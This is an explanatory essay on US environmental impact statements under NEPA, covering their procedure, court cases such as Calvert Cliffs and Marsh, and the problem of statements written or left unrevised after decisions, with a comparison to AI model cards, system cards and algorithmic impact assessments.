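# Environmental Impact Statements and AI Impact Documents: Does After-the-Fact Review Leave Both Out of Date?

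## What an environmental impact statement is, and three meanings of after-the-fact review

An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a detailed document that a United States federal agency must write before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, created this requirement. The Senate passed the act unanimously and the House of Representatives passed it by 372 votes to 15 in 1969, the year an oil spill fouled the coast at Santa Barbara and the Cuyahoga River caught fire. More than 100 countries have since adopted policies modeled on NEPA.

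Since about 2018, people who write AI rules have borrowed the idea. Some governments ask for an impact assessment before an office may use an automated system to make decisions about people, and companies that develop AI models publish reports on them at release. Critics of the EIS say that it became a justification for choices agencies had already made, and that agencies seldom revised it once a project was under way. If they are right, the AI documents may have the same problems, perhaps in a worse form, because software changes faster than physical structures do. These criticisms concern after-the-fact review, which can mean three different things. Knowing the EIS procedure helps to tell them apart.

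### One dam, from proposal to decision

Suppose a federal agency wants to dam a river for water supply. NEPA applies because the agency itself would do the work. It would also apply to a private company's dam that needed federal money or a federal permit. Some projects that need federal permits are not obviously federal, and teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give building an antenna and launching a rocket as examples.

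The agency first decides how much review the dam needs. The lightest level is a categorical exclusion. Each agency lists the types of action it has found to have no significant environmental effect, individually or together, and these need no further study unless the circumstances are unusual. Highway officials exclude bicycle lanes, noise barriers and landscaping. The lists can be too broad. Regulators approved BP's exploration plan for the well behind the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill under a categorical exclusion.

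If no exclusion fits and the agency cannot tell how serious the effects would be, it writes an environmental assessment, a short document on the need for the project, the alternatives and the likely effects. The assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which closes the review, or in a decision to prepare a full EIS. An agency planning a large dam would probably go straight to the EIS, since flooding a valley clearly has significant effects.

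From there, the steps usually follow the order that staff of the House Natural Resources Committee (2024) set out in a hearing memo. Some details will change because a law that President Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2026 requires agencies to rewrite their procedures by 1 June 2027, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

The agency begins with a notice of intent, which announces that it will prepare a statement. The next step is scoping, which became standard at the end of the 1970s. The agency and the public settle which effects and alternatives the agency will study. Fishermen may ask it to study the salmon run, and a town downstream may ask it to study flood risk. Opponents may want it to compare the dam with a smaller dam, with repairs to leaking pipes, or with no project. An effect that nobody raises during scoping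 is hard to add later.

Then the agency writes a draft. The act requires the draft to cover the project's environmental effects, the harms the agency cannot avoid if the project goes ahead, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources, which for a dam includes the valley floor. The public has at least 45 days to comment. The agency answers the comments, publishes the final statement and waits 30 days before issuing the record of decision, which states what it chose.

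R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, reports that the procedure takes an average of 4.5 years for projects that need an EIS. A quarter of the statements took more than six years, and 9.5 percent of projects took more than ten. A fish survey from the first season can therefore be several years old when the agency signs the record of decision, before construction starts. Agencies may soon have less reason to update it. David Bookbinder's *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), a memo against the new law while it was still a bill, quotes a provision under which agencies need not consider research that appears after the notice of intent. An EIS can thus be out of date on the day the agency finishes it, regardless of what happens to the project afterwards.

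Later changes may require the agency to prepare a supplemental statement before it continues with the project. For example, the agency may decide to raise the dam by thirty feet, or a biologist may find an endangered mussel below the site. Regulators and courts developed the legal test for when a supplement is required from 1978 onward. Opponents can sue if they think the original EIS was inadequate or the agency should have supplemented it.

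### Disclosure without a duty to choose the least harm

Nothing in this sequence requires the agency to choose the least damaging alternative. It may write that the dam will end the salmon run, explain that it values the water more, and build the dam. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that NEPA prescribes a process and no particular result, so an agency may make an unwise decision as long as it is informed. Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, may still block the dam.

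Congress relied on information and publicity instead. The act, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025) reproduces alongside proposed changes, requires the agency to make the statement available to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The statement must also "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes". An official who has the fish survey may choose differently, and may choose more carefully knowing that the newspapers have it too.

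The review also gave environmental groups time to organize and to educate the public about a project, as Bookbinder (2026) pointed out in an earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*. This effect depended little on the quality of the document, and faster reviews leave the groups less time.

Because the law requires the agency only to know and disclose the effects, the EIS can influence the decision only before officials make it. If the law instead required the agency to choose the least harmful dam, a court could enforce that duty even after officials had made up their minds.

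### The late statement, court review and follow-up

A late statement is an EIS that an agency writes after it has in effect made the decision. Suppose the engineers chose the dam site two years before the notice of intent, and the agency has since bought land and promised water to two cities. The agency can still follow every step in the proper order, but its staff are now describing alternatives that nobody intends to build, and they have good reason to make those alternatives look worse than the dam. A reader can rarely tell from the text that the document has become a justification, because an honest comparison may have the same chapters and even the same figures. Better evidence is when the agency committed money and whether it ever changed a plan in response to what it learned.

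Another kind of after-the-fact review happens in court, when someone sues and judges examine the finished document. The general statute for such cases is the Administrative Procedure Act. A court may set aside an agency's action under the act if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. In a dispute over an EIS, the judges ask whether the agency took a serious look at the effects and the alternatives, but they do not check whether the predictions in the EIS came true.

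The effect of a successful lawsuit depends on the remedy. Remand sends the flawed document back to the agency for correction. Vacatur also cancels the approval that relied on the document, so work on the dam must stop until the agency approves it again. Courts could also issue injunctions to halt work, in some cases before ruling on whether the agency had broken the law. Joule Post reports that since 3 December 2026, remand has been the only remedy for a flawed review, and that the project may proceed while the agency makes its corrections.

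After vacatur, the agency has to reconsider a dam that no longer has permission. If the court only remands, the agency rewrites the analysis while contractors build the dam, so the corrected EIS also comes late. In practice, the two remedies differ less than this suggests. Bookbinder, who opposed the change, concedes in a footnote that judges had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, because they expected the agency to reach the same result again and saw little gain in delaying that result.

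The prospect of a lawsuit also affects how officials write an EIS. An official who fears vacatur has a reason to include every effect a plaintiff might raise, however minor, and to word each finding with a judge in mind. The EIS may become very long and of little use to the person deciding about the dam. The official may also prefer to leave a finished text alone, since a revision gives opponents something new to challenge.

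Removing the threat of vacatur could weaken the reviews themselves. Bookbinder, who opposes the bill, expects agencies to put "absolutely minimal effort" into reviews once a bad one poses no danger to the project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supported the bill's aims, reached a similar view of an earlier House bill with the same remedy. In *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, IFP argues that the earlier bill would give developers the most predictability but weaken agencies' incentives to comply. Both Bookbinder and IFP argue from incentives, and neither measures how agencies behaved under the threat of vacatur.

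Follow-up means checking a project's actual effects against the predictions once it is running. For a dam, this could include checking whether as many salmon climbed the fish ladder as the agency predicted, and whether the reservoir silted up at the rate given in the final statement. These checks have to come after the fact, because nobody can measure how a river responds to a dam before it is built. The harm arises when nobody makes them. An agency that overestimates how well a fish ladder will work at one dam will repeat the mistake at the next, and people downstream may never learn that a measure the agency promised them has failed. NEPA requires five things in a statement, and a plan for follow-up is not one of them.

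The claim that after-the-fact review weakened the EIS is therefore several claims, with different remedies. Critics of late statements will want agencies to start writing earlier, and critics of defensive statements may want judges to play a smaller role. The remedy for missing follow-up is more after-the-fact review.

### The AI documents, and whether they keep up

A model card is a short document that reports an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. The developer usually writes it, and prospective users can read it to judge whether the model suits their purpose.

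A system card is a longer report by an AI developer on a released model and its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It also covers the developer's tests for serious risks, for example whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured assessment of how an automated system may affect people, such as applicants for a loan or a public benefit. The organization that plans to use the system normally completes the AIA before using it. The AIA is the AI document most closely related to the EIS.

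Unlike an agency preparing an environmental impact statement, a developer who writes a model card or system card holds no scoping meeting, need not invite public comment and issues no record of decision. Both kinds of document can also cover only part of a larger project. In a hypothetical example from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a company builds a new 5G phone network. NEPA would probably apply at various points, such as the building of antennas, but perhaps nobody would assess the network as a whole. Similarly, a model card can describe a model accurately but leave out the product that a company has built around it.

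Like an EIS, these documents are finished before the dam or the software they describe goes into use. Does the document then stay fixed while the dam or the software changes?

Once built, a dam stays on its site and usually keeps the same height for decades. Most changes happen around it, as towns grow, rainfall shifts or operators adjust when they release water. The developer of a deployed AI system, by contrast, can alter the system itself every week. It can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, all under the same product name. A test result from before release may soon describe a system no longer in use.

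A developer can also keep its document current more easily than an agency can. An agency that supplements an EIS has normally had to publish a new draft and take comments on it, while a developer can correct a model card in an afternoon. Rerunning the tests behind the card takes longer and costs much more.

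## 1970 to 1978: courts make the statement enforceable and agencies begin writing for judges

Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, had argued since 1963 that the United States needed a national policy on the environment. In 1969 he told a Senate committee that the law needed an "action-forcing, operational aspect" in addition to a declaration of good intentions. The committee's chairman, Henry Jackson, replied that Congress could, for example, require the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, to make an environmental finding whenever it granted a permit. *Is That All?* (Houck 2001), a law professor's review of Caldwell's later book on NEPA, reports that the two men had arranged this exchange beforehand.

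The act followed their plan. Section 101 sets out environmental goals, and section 102 lists procedures, including the detailed statement. Houck explains that judges found the goals hard to enforce because they were so broad. If a law forbids highways through public parks, a judge can look at a map and see whether a road breaks it. But under section 101 the government should attain "the widest range of beneficial uses of the environment", and a lawyer could cite that phrase to argue for damming the Colorado River or for leaving it alone. A judge can much more easily establish whether an agency has written a statement.

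Congress did not say who would make agencies write environmental impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality could study problems and advise the President, but it could not give orders to other agencies. The Senate had voted to recognize a right to a healthful environment, which citizens might have enforced in court, but House and Senate negotiators removed it because they feared it would lead to lawsuits.

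### Calvert Cliffs and enforcement by lawsuit

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its rules for complying with NEPA on 3 December 1970, eleven months after the act took effect. Its staff would write a statement for each plant, but the rules restricted what the commission would do with it:

- The boards that held licensing hearings did not have to consider environmental effects unless someone at the hearing raised them.
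- At hearings announced before 4 March 1971, nobody could raise any environmental issue other than radiation.
- The boards could not weigh water pollution and certain other harms for themselves if another agency had certified that the plant met its standards.
- If the commission had approved a plant's construction before NEPA applied, it would not consider changing the design until the plant was finished and needed an operating license.

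Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged all four rules and won. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the ruling, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The commission had argued that its statements did "accompany" each application through review, as the act requires. The court answered that Congress must have meant the boards to weigh what the statements contained, not just receive them "unopened". It also rejected the commission's reliance on other agencies' certificates. An agency that certifies a plant's discharges checks that they stay below a limit, but only the commission could weigh the remaining damage against the value of the electricity.

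The rule on plants already under construction would have produced late statements. The commission was willing to study these plants during construction, but it refused to act on what it learned. The court pointed out that changes to a finished plant may cost so much that the commission would tolerate the harm instead, and the license hearing could become "a hollow exercise". It told the commission to consider changes during construction and to think very seriously about a temporary halt, but it did not order one.

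Wright's opinion gave agencies discretion over the goals in section 101, so a court probably could not overturn a decision on its merits unless the agency had weighed costs and benefits arbitrarily or had clearly given the environment too little weight. But the procedures in section 102 were "judicially enforceable duties", and neither cost nor delay excused an agency from them. A court had to reverse a decision if the agency had not weighed the environmental effects fully and in good faith. The commission could therefore correct its review and license the same plant, and the Calvert Cliffs reactors were running by 1976.

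Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) treated the ruling as a warning to every federal agency. Many lawsuits followed. Suits over highway locations rose from 17 in 1970 to 48 in 1972, according to a count cited by Houck. Deutsch's *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years* put the number of federal cases interpreting the act at almost 500.

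Private groups brought these suits because no official had the job. Houck thinks many judges would have turned the Calvert Cliffs plaintiffs away, since the act gave citizens no express right to sue. Wright had ordered Louisiana schools to desegregate and heard officials make many excuses for delay.

The commission wrote its rules more than seven months before this ruling, so fear of strict judges probably doesn't explain them. In this case the commission planned on its own to prepare its statements late, and a court reviewing the rules after the fact tried to make it prepare them earlier.

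### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

The most famous impact statement of the period concerned a pipeline that oil companies had planned before NEPA existed. The companies announced a large oil find at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, in March 1968. In February 1969 they announced an 800-mile pipeline across the state, and in June they applied to the Interior Department for permission to cross federal land. The first pipe reached the port of Valdez from Japan on 13 September 1969, more than three months before NEPA took effect, according to *Countdown to Construction*, a chronology by Alyeska, the company the owners formed to build and run the pipeline.

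Accounts differ on when the government issued the permit. *Environmental Trade Offs and Other Choices* (1974), an article in the research institute magazine *Resources*, describes the first lawsuit as a challenge to the department's permit and reports that the Secretary of the Interior "again issued" it in 1972. If so, the permit came before the statement, which was plainly late.

The court records show a different sequence. Three conservation groups sued on 26 March 1970. On 23 April, Judge Hart (1970), in *Wilderness Society v. Hickel*, found that the department was "ready to issue" a permit for a construction road and ordered it not to. He also rejected the department's attempt to treat the road separately from the pipeline. He found that the applications were in effect one application, and that the department had not complied with NEPA for the two together.

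The department published a draft statement in January 1971. Many readers thought it inadequate, and a new Secretary, Rogers Morton, ordered a thorough restudy. The final six-volume statement appeared on 20 March 1972. Seven weeks later Morton (1972), in *Statement By Secretary Of The Interior Rogers C.B. Morton*, announced that he would grant the right-of-way. He had still not issued a permit when the case reached the appeals court, and Judge Wright (1973), in *Wilderness Society v. Morton*, referred to his "stated intention" of granting one.

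By then, a trial judge had found in *Wilderness Society v. Morton* (1972) that the statement satisfied NEPA. The appeals court blocked the pipeline anyway, under a 1920 law that limited the right-of-way to the pipe and 25 feet on either side. Because that law was enough to stop the project, the judges declined to rule on the statement.

Congress then passed an act, dated 16 November 1973 and now in Title 43 of the U.S. Code, that ordered officials to issue the permits "without further action" under NEPA and barred almost all court challenges. The government and the companies signed the main permit in January 1974, on the 23rd according to *Design Review, Trans-Alaska Oil Pipeline, 1974-1976* (Williams 1982), an account by the staff geologist of the federal office that supervised the work, and on the 3rd according to Alyeska. Construction of the road from Prudhoe Bay to the Yukon River began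 on 29 April 1974, and crews laid the first pipe in March 1975.

The final statement came almost two years before the permit, which came before the main construction. Alyeska's chronology shows one exception, a shorter road from Livengood to the Yukon that crews built in the winter of 1969–70.

The statement still came late in the process of choosing a route. Environmental groups wanted the department to consider a line through Canada, which would have avoided the tanker voyage from Valdez. Morton rejected it partly because it would take three to five years longer and because he wanted a line wholly under American control. He also objected that the environmental and engineering studies of a Canadian route were unfinished. The companies had been designing the Alaskan line since 1969, so any other route was bound to look less ready. Even when an agency's preference is honest, its statement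 will favor a project that someone has already paid to design.

The design kept changing after the statement. The original plan, according to a PBS chronology, was to bury the whole pipeline, but hot oil can thaw frozen ground and leave a buried pipe without support. Williams describes the plan developing over seven years from a crude map to a sophisticated design, and credits both the government's reviews and the company's efforts to meet objections. He does not separate the effect of the environmental statement from that of ordinary engineering review.

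Much of this work came after March 1972. When the federal office finished its preliminary review in mid-1974, ten design questions remained open, including slope erosion and the strength of frozen soils. The office approved the support design for the raised sections only after September 1976, four and a half years after the final statement. Some permit applications were based on very little information about the ground, and later drilling forced many changes. GAO's *Planning and Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors, also found that planners had worked from minimal site data.

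The supervising office reviewed these changes, but under the 1973 act nobody had to update the environmental statement or ask the public about them. State officials had chosen the construction road's location, and in some places the road later blocked better routes for the pipeline. The court in *Calvert Cliffs* had warned that building first could have this effect.

### The early critics and the reply to them

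In 1973 Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, published *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA*. He knew of no solid evidence that making officials explain their decisions in detail improved those decisions, and he thought faith in better procedure was mostly myth. He preferred to let citizens sue over the environmental damage itself. He had drafted a Michigan law that let them do so, and he later found that environmental groups won about half the cases they brought under it, at an average cost of little more than $2,000.

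The fullest early study was *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, by the political scientists Friesema and Culhane (1976). They had read several hundred statements and taken part in about 100 reviews, mostly by sending in comments. They found that agencies usually wrote the statement late in planning and used it to argue for the project.

One statement, for a scenic road in New Mexico, used a mail survey answered by five percent of local merchants to predict how much they would gain, and estimated tourist spending by assuming that the road would be full. The Army Corps of Engineers claimed that a dam would improve the air by drowning a pine grove, because the trees gave off "noxious emissions". The statements were weakest on social effects. One might predict that an energy project would double a county's population but leave out the effects on crime,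 public services and people's homes.

Critics often blamed piecemeal decision-making. Helen Ingram argued in the 1970s that agencies decide in small, separate steps, and that this limits how much environmental information reaches the people in charge. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making* (1976) observed that opponents had challenged many highway projects, but nobody had evaluated the highway program as a whole. An agency has already decided to rely on roads before it writes an impact statement for one stretch of highway.

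Friesema and Culhane agreed that agencies decide step by step, but they put more weight on money and pride. The Corps took about ten years to bring a project from planning to construction. After working on a project for several years and proposing it in public, its officials had a lot to lose by admitting that the project was a bad idea. Agencies were also afraid of looking foolish, so they kept a proposal private until they had solved the problems they could foresee, and by then they were committed to it. Friesema and Culhane saw a contradiction in NEPA, which required both a thorough evaluation and public review before the agency had made up its mind.

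Even so, they thought the process worked rather well politically. An agency had to circulate its draft and respond to the comments, so it heard from people its officials seldom met. They compared the comments on nearly all the Forest Service's 1973 statements with the everyday contacts of 28 district rangers. Loggers, ranchers and other users and developers of the land accounted for two-thirds of the rangers' contacts but only 17 percent of the comments. Environmental groups accounted for 7 percent of the contacts and a quarter of the comments.

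The comments could also reach officials outside the agency. When the Soil Conservation Service planned a small watershed project in Idaho, it dismissed a warning that a trout stream would run too low. The project also needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which took the warning seriously and made protection of the trout a condition, and that condition ended the project. Friesema and Culhane estimated that agencies changed, at least to some degree, about half of the decisions in which the two researchers took part. They were judging their own influence and had no comparable group of projects without comments, so their estimate is better evidence that comments could matter than that they changed half of the decisions.

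They also reported that the statements rarely improved, and that when one did, the agency became less likely to change its decision. They gave no numbers for this, but it makes sense once agencies expected lawsuits. After *Calvert Cliffs*, the statement served as evidence that the agency had weighed the effects properly. If a critic found a gap, officials could add a chapter and be safer in court without changing the project. Houck describes agencies that finish their plans and then treat the review as part of the defense. Caldwell eventually complained that lawyers had taken over the act, and that the work of preparing statements had crowded out the act's goals.

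Houck replies to Caldwell that without the lawsuits there would have been very little to take over. The Corps of Engineers at first claimed that NEPA did not apply to several hundred water projects already under way, and lost in court. The Atomic Energy Commission was one of the more cooperative agencies. Some offices stayed hostile for years. In 1976 a mining official at the Interior Department objected when a review called mined land "disturbed", because the Sierra Club used that kind of word. Friesema and Culhane also found that the threat of a lawsuit made officials take detailed comments seriously, and that agencies had begun to hire people with broader training and drop some bad proposals before the public saw them.

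We can't know what would have happened in the 1970s without the lawsuits, but the record of the first two years supports Houck's view. Agencies resisted a plain duty to consider the environment, and advice from the Council on Environmental Quality would probably not have made them carry it out. But even with the lawsuits, agencies still had the same reasons to write statements late, and officials had a new reason to spend their effort on the document.

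### Two Supreme Court cases and the 1978 regulations

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Sierra Club asked for a single statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, where the Interior Department was considering many separate mines and leases. The Supreme Court refused to require one because NEPA requires a statement only for a proposal, and the department had studied the region but had not proposed a plan for it. A court could not make an agency start a statement while the agency was still deciding what to propose. But if several related proposals were pending, the agency had to consider their combined effects.

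The ruling makes practical sense, since an agency can hardly describe the effects of a plan that does not exist. It also let agencies settle the larger questions without a statement. Houck argues that *Kleppe* helped confine NEPA to small decisions that agencies had largely made already.

In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), a nuclear licensing case, the Supreme Court held that courts may not impose procedures beyond those in the statutes and the agency's own rules. Lower-court judges had wanted more searching hearings on nuclear waste. The case also involved a citizens' group that wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to consider energy conservation as an alternative to a plant in Michigan, but had told the commission little about the idea. The Court ruled that people who want an agency to study an alternative must explain it well enough, and early enough, for officials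 to respond, so opponents could no longer safely mention an idea in passing and sue over it later.

The executive branch responded to some of the same complaints with new rules. Until then, the Council on Environmental Quality had issued only guidelines, which agencies could treat as suggestions. President Jimmy Carter authorized it in 1977 to write binding regulations, which it issued in November 1978. Houck regards the regulations as the second event that saved the act, after *Calvert Cliffs*.

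To prevent late statements, the regulations required an agency to prepare the statement early enough to contribute to the decision, and barred it from using the statement to justify a choice already made. Until the agency issued its record of decision, it could take no step that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives. Private applicants could still work on their designs, however, so this rule would not have stopped the oil companies from getting years ahead in designing their favored route.

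To make statements shorter, the regulations set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Because these limits were only "normal," agencies could exceed them, and officials who feared lawsuits had reason to do so. The regulations also called for plain language and for analysis instead of an encyclopedia of facts.

After the final statement, officials had to explain their choice in a record of decision. They had to list the alternatives they had considered, name the one that was best for the environment, and say whether they had adopted every practicable measure to reduce the harm and, if not, why not. An agency could still build a dam that harmed salmon, but it had to acknowledge publicly that another option would have done less damage.

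Scoping dealt with both the length and the lateness of statements. The lead agency had to invite other agencies, affected tribes, the applicant and the public to take part. It could set minor effects aside with a brief explanation of why they did not matter, and it divided the work among the participating agencies.

Scoping could make a statement much more useful. If everyone agrees at the start that a dam's main dangers are to salmon and to a town downstream, biologists can begin counting fish that season, and the statement can omit a long section on local geology. Scoping also could partly resolve the contradiction that Friesema and Culhane had described, because the public heard about a proposal before the agency had finished defending it. If the Interior Department had held a scoping meeting on the Alaskan pipeline early in 1970, engineers might have studied the Canadian route while their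 findings could still affect the choice.

The same early agreement can shut people out. Most people who come to a scoping meeting already know about the project and can spare the time. A family who learns two years later that trucks will pass their house may find that the agency has hired its consultants, finished its traffic counts and dropped the alternative that would have helped them. They can still comment on the draft, but they are now asking the agency to do new work and accept a delay. After *Vermont Yankee*, they also had to show that they had given the agency a fair chance to respond.

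The regulations required agencies to revise the scope if the proposal changed substantially or significant new information arrived. The agency itself decided whether a change was substantial, at a point when reopening the scope would delay its work. A separate rule on supplements covered changes that came after the statement was finished.

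## 1978 to 2004: when a finished statement must be supplemented

NEPA lists what an environmental impact statement must contain, but it has no provision for a finished statement that goes out of date. The Council on Environmental Quality addressed this in its 1978 regulations, which required an agency to write a supplemental statement in two cases. The first was when the agency made substantial changes to the proposed action that were relevant to the environment. The second was when significant new circumstances or information appeared that were relevant to the environment and bore on the action or its effects. An agency could also supplement a statement if it thought this would serve the act's purposes.

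The second trigger, new information, is harder to apply than the first. An agency knows when it has changed a project, for example by raising a dam thirty feet, but someone has to notice new information and persuade the agency that it matters. The regulations required agencies to judge significance by context (the places and people affected) and intensity (how severe the effect would be). They listed ten factors for intensity, including public health, scientific uncertainty and harm to endangered species.

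In its answers to forty common questions, the Council on Environmental Quality (1981) advised agencies, as a rule of thumb, to carefully reexamine any statement more than five years old if they had not yet carried out the project or if the statement covered an ongoing program. Age alone did not require a supplement, so the agency still had to ask whether either trigger applied. The surveys behind a five-year-old statement could be several years older.

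The triggers stayed in the regulations for decades. The Council then withdrew the regulations, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. The Council's website now marks the five-year advice as withdrawn too. That advice was probably among the guidance documents covered by the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), which took effect on 29 June 2026. Some agencies have their own rules. Under the Federal Transit Administration's *Supplementations and Re-evaluations*, for example, a transit project needs another environmental review if it sits idle for three years.

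### The Elk Creek Dam

The leading case on supplements, *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), concerned a dam on Elk Creek, which flows into the Rogue River in southwest Oregon. The Rogue is famous for its salmon and steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea. In 1962 Congress authorized the Army Corps of Engineers to build three dams in the river's basin, mainly to control floods. The Corps finished Lost Creek Dam in 1977 and Applegate Dam in 1981. Elk Creek Dam was to be 238 feet high and cost about $100 million. Justice John Paul Stevens set out its history in the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

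The Corps completed its environmental impact statement in 1971 and began buying land and moving residents. It acknowledged that it did not know enough about turbidity (the cloudiness of the water) and recommended more studies. It drafted a supplement in 1975 but stopped work at the governor's request until it could see how Lost Creek Dam affected the river.

This delay gave the Corps a rare chance to check an earlier prediction before making a similar one. In a 1979 study, the Corps compared its 1974 forecasts for Lost Creek with measurements taken after that dam began operating. The results increased its confidence in the computer model it was also using for Elk Creek. The comparison could inform a decision because the Corps had yet to build Elk Creek, which was on the same river system.

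In the final supplement, published in December 1980, the Corps predicted that Elk Creek Dam might at times warm the Rogue by one or two degrees Fahrenheit and might also add one to three units of turbidity, where ten units impair fly-fishing. The Corps expected the cloudier water to have no major effect on fish production, though the dams together might occasionally spoil the fishing. Elk Creek Dam would keep many salmon and steelhead from their spawning grounds, and the Corps had built a hatchery to make up for the loss.

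A Corps official approved the dam in February 1982, and Congress funded it in August 1985. Two months later, four Oregon groups sued. They argued, among other things, that the Corps needed to prepare a second supplement because of two documents written after the first supplement.

One document was a February 1985 memo by two biologists at the state's fish and wildlife department. They estimated that a one-degree Celsius rise in the river's January temperature would reduce the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 percent. They also reported that 76 percent of the fall chinook in 1979, and 32 percent in 1980, had died before spawning, and they suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed. The other was a set of federal soil maps from 1982, which the groups read as evidence that Elk Creek Dam would make the water cloudier than the Corps had predicted.

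The Corps answered in January 1986 with a Supplemental Information Report, which its rules allowed when a supplement was clearly unnecessary. State scientists had since lowered the estimated loss of young salmon to between 30 and 40 percent. The Corps calculated that the dam would noticeably warm the river in only three months of the year it studied, by at most 0.6 degrees. It pointed out that some salmon had died without spawning even before Lost Creek Dam closed, and that no similar outbreak of disease had followed the closing of Applegate Dam. Two outside experts hired by the Corps found serious faults in the state study the memo relied on.

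The trial judge, James Burns, accepted the Corps' explanation, and construction began in 1986. By then the 1980 supplement was just over five years old, so it was due for reexamination anyway under the Council's advice. The Corps had reexamined it, but only after being sued.

In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed Burns on four points:

- The Corps had not properly studied the combined effects of the three dams.
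- It had not included a complete plan for mitigation, meaning measures to reduce or make up for the harm.
- It had not analyzed the worst case where the effects were uncertain.
- It had not taken enough care over the two new documents, which the court considered significant and probably accurate, and it had to write a second supplement.

Burns then ordered the Corps to stop building the dam, which had reached about a third of its planned height. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the last three points but did not appeal the first.

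### The test the Supreme Court adopted

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Corps but confirmed that agencies sometimes have to supplement a finished statement. Stevens derived this duty from the purpose of NEPA and treated the Council's regulations as support. He reasoned that Congress did not want an agency to act without the facts and discover its mistake too late to undo the damage. It would make little sense to let officials ignore new evidence of harm just because they had initially approved a project.

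Under *Marsh*, an agency must supplement its statement if major federal action remains to be taken and new information is enough to show that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent the agency has not already considered.

The agency decides whether the information meets this standard, after taking a "hard look" at it. If opponents sue, a court may overturn a refusal to supplement only if it was arbitrary or capricious. The groups had wanted judges to decide for themselves whether the new information was significant. Stevens replied that the dispute was mainly about facts, such as how warm the river would get and how many fish would die, and that the agency had the expertise to settle it. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts, even if a judge finds the other side more convincing.

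Judges still have to read the record, so an agency cannot win simply by arguing that it needs to finish the project. Stevens had little doubt that the Corps would have had to write a second supplement if everything in the two documents had been both new and accurate. But the Corps had examined the claims and given reasons for concluding that no part was both accurate and significant.

The ruling gave agencies a good reason to study new information, but also a way to avoid revising the statement. A Supplemental Information Report was quicker to produce than a supplement, which needed a draft and a final version, and the Corps could use the report to defend the existing analysis. Someone who read only the 1980 supplement would not learn that state biologists had questioned its conclusions about the salmon.

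### *Robertson* and promises to reduce harm

The Court decided *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* together with *Marsh*. The case concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State that needed a Forest Service permit and threatened a herd of mule deer. The Ninth Circuit had required a complete mitigation plan for this project too, and a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court held that NEPA requires neither. An agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail to present the effects fairly, but it does not have to adopt a plan. Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

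This follows from NEPA's focus on procedure, but a prediction may depend heavily on mitigation. At Elk Creek, the Corps could accept the loss of spawning grounds because it expected a hatchery to replace the fish. The official who approved the dam also listed measures to replace lost wildlife habitat, but wrote only that the Corps would "most likely" take them. If an agency predicts little harm because of a measure that it later drops, the prediction may be wrong even though the statement met every legal requirement.

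The Council on Environmental Quality had recognized this problem in 1981. It advised agencies to state how likely they were to carry out each measure and to mention any history of failing to enforce such measures. A reader could then discount the promises but still could not use NEPA to force an agency to keep them.

### Which new information persuades a court

The *Marsh* test depends heavily on what counts as "significant". In *Acting with No Regret*, Smith and Kanatas, two lawyers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed how appeals courts applied the test over the following 25 years. They report that the courts usually upheld the agency's refusal to supplement. The courts commonly asked whether the new information gave a "seriously different picture" of the project's effects, and seldom made serious use of the Council's ten factors.

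Opponents did best with evidence that a species might not survive. The federal Bureau of Land Management wrote statements for its logging plans between 1979 and 1983. In 1987 it decided not to supplement them, although by then scientists had serious doubts that the northern spotted owl could survive logging at the planned rate. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1993 that the bureau should have supplemented them. The bureau had argued that it would cover the new evidence in its next plans, but those were years late and it was still logging under the old ones.

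In another case, the Environmental Protection Agency warned the Corps that a dam in West Virginia would bring zebra mussels, an invasive species, into a river and destroy the native mussels. The Corps answered that zebra mussels would arrive anyway, but a fisheries professor disputed this. A Corps biologist made two phone calls to colleagues, who repeated that the infestation was inevitable, and the Corps left the statement unchanged. In 1996 the appeals court found that the Corps had not examined the information properly, so it sent the matter back without deciding whether the information was significant.

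Courts rejected claims for several reasons:

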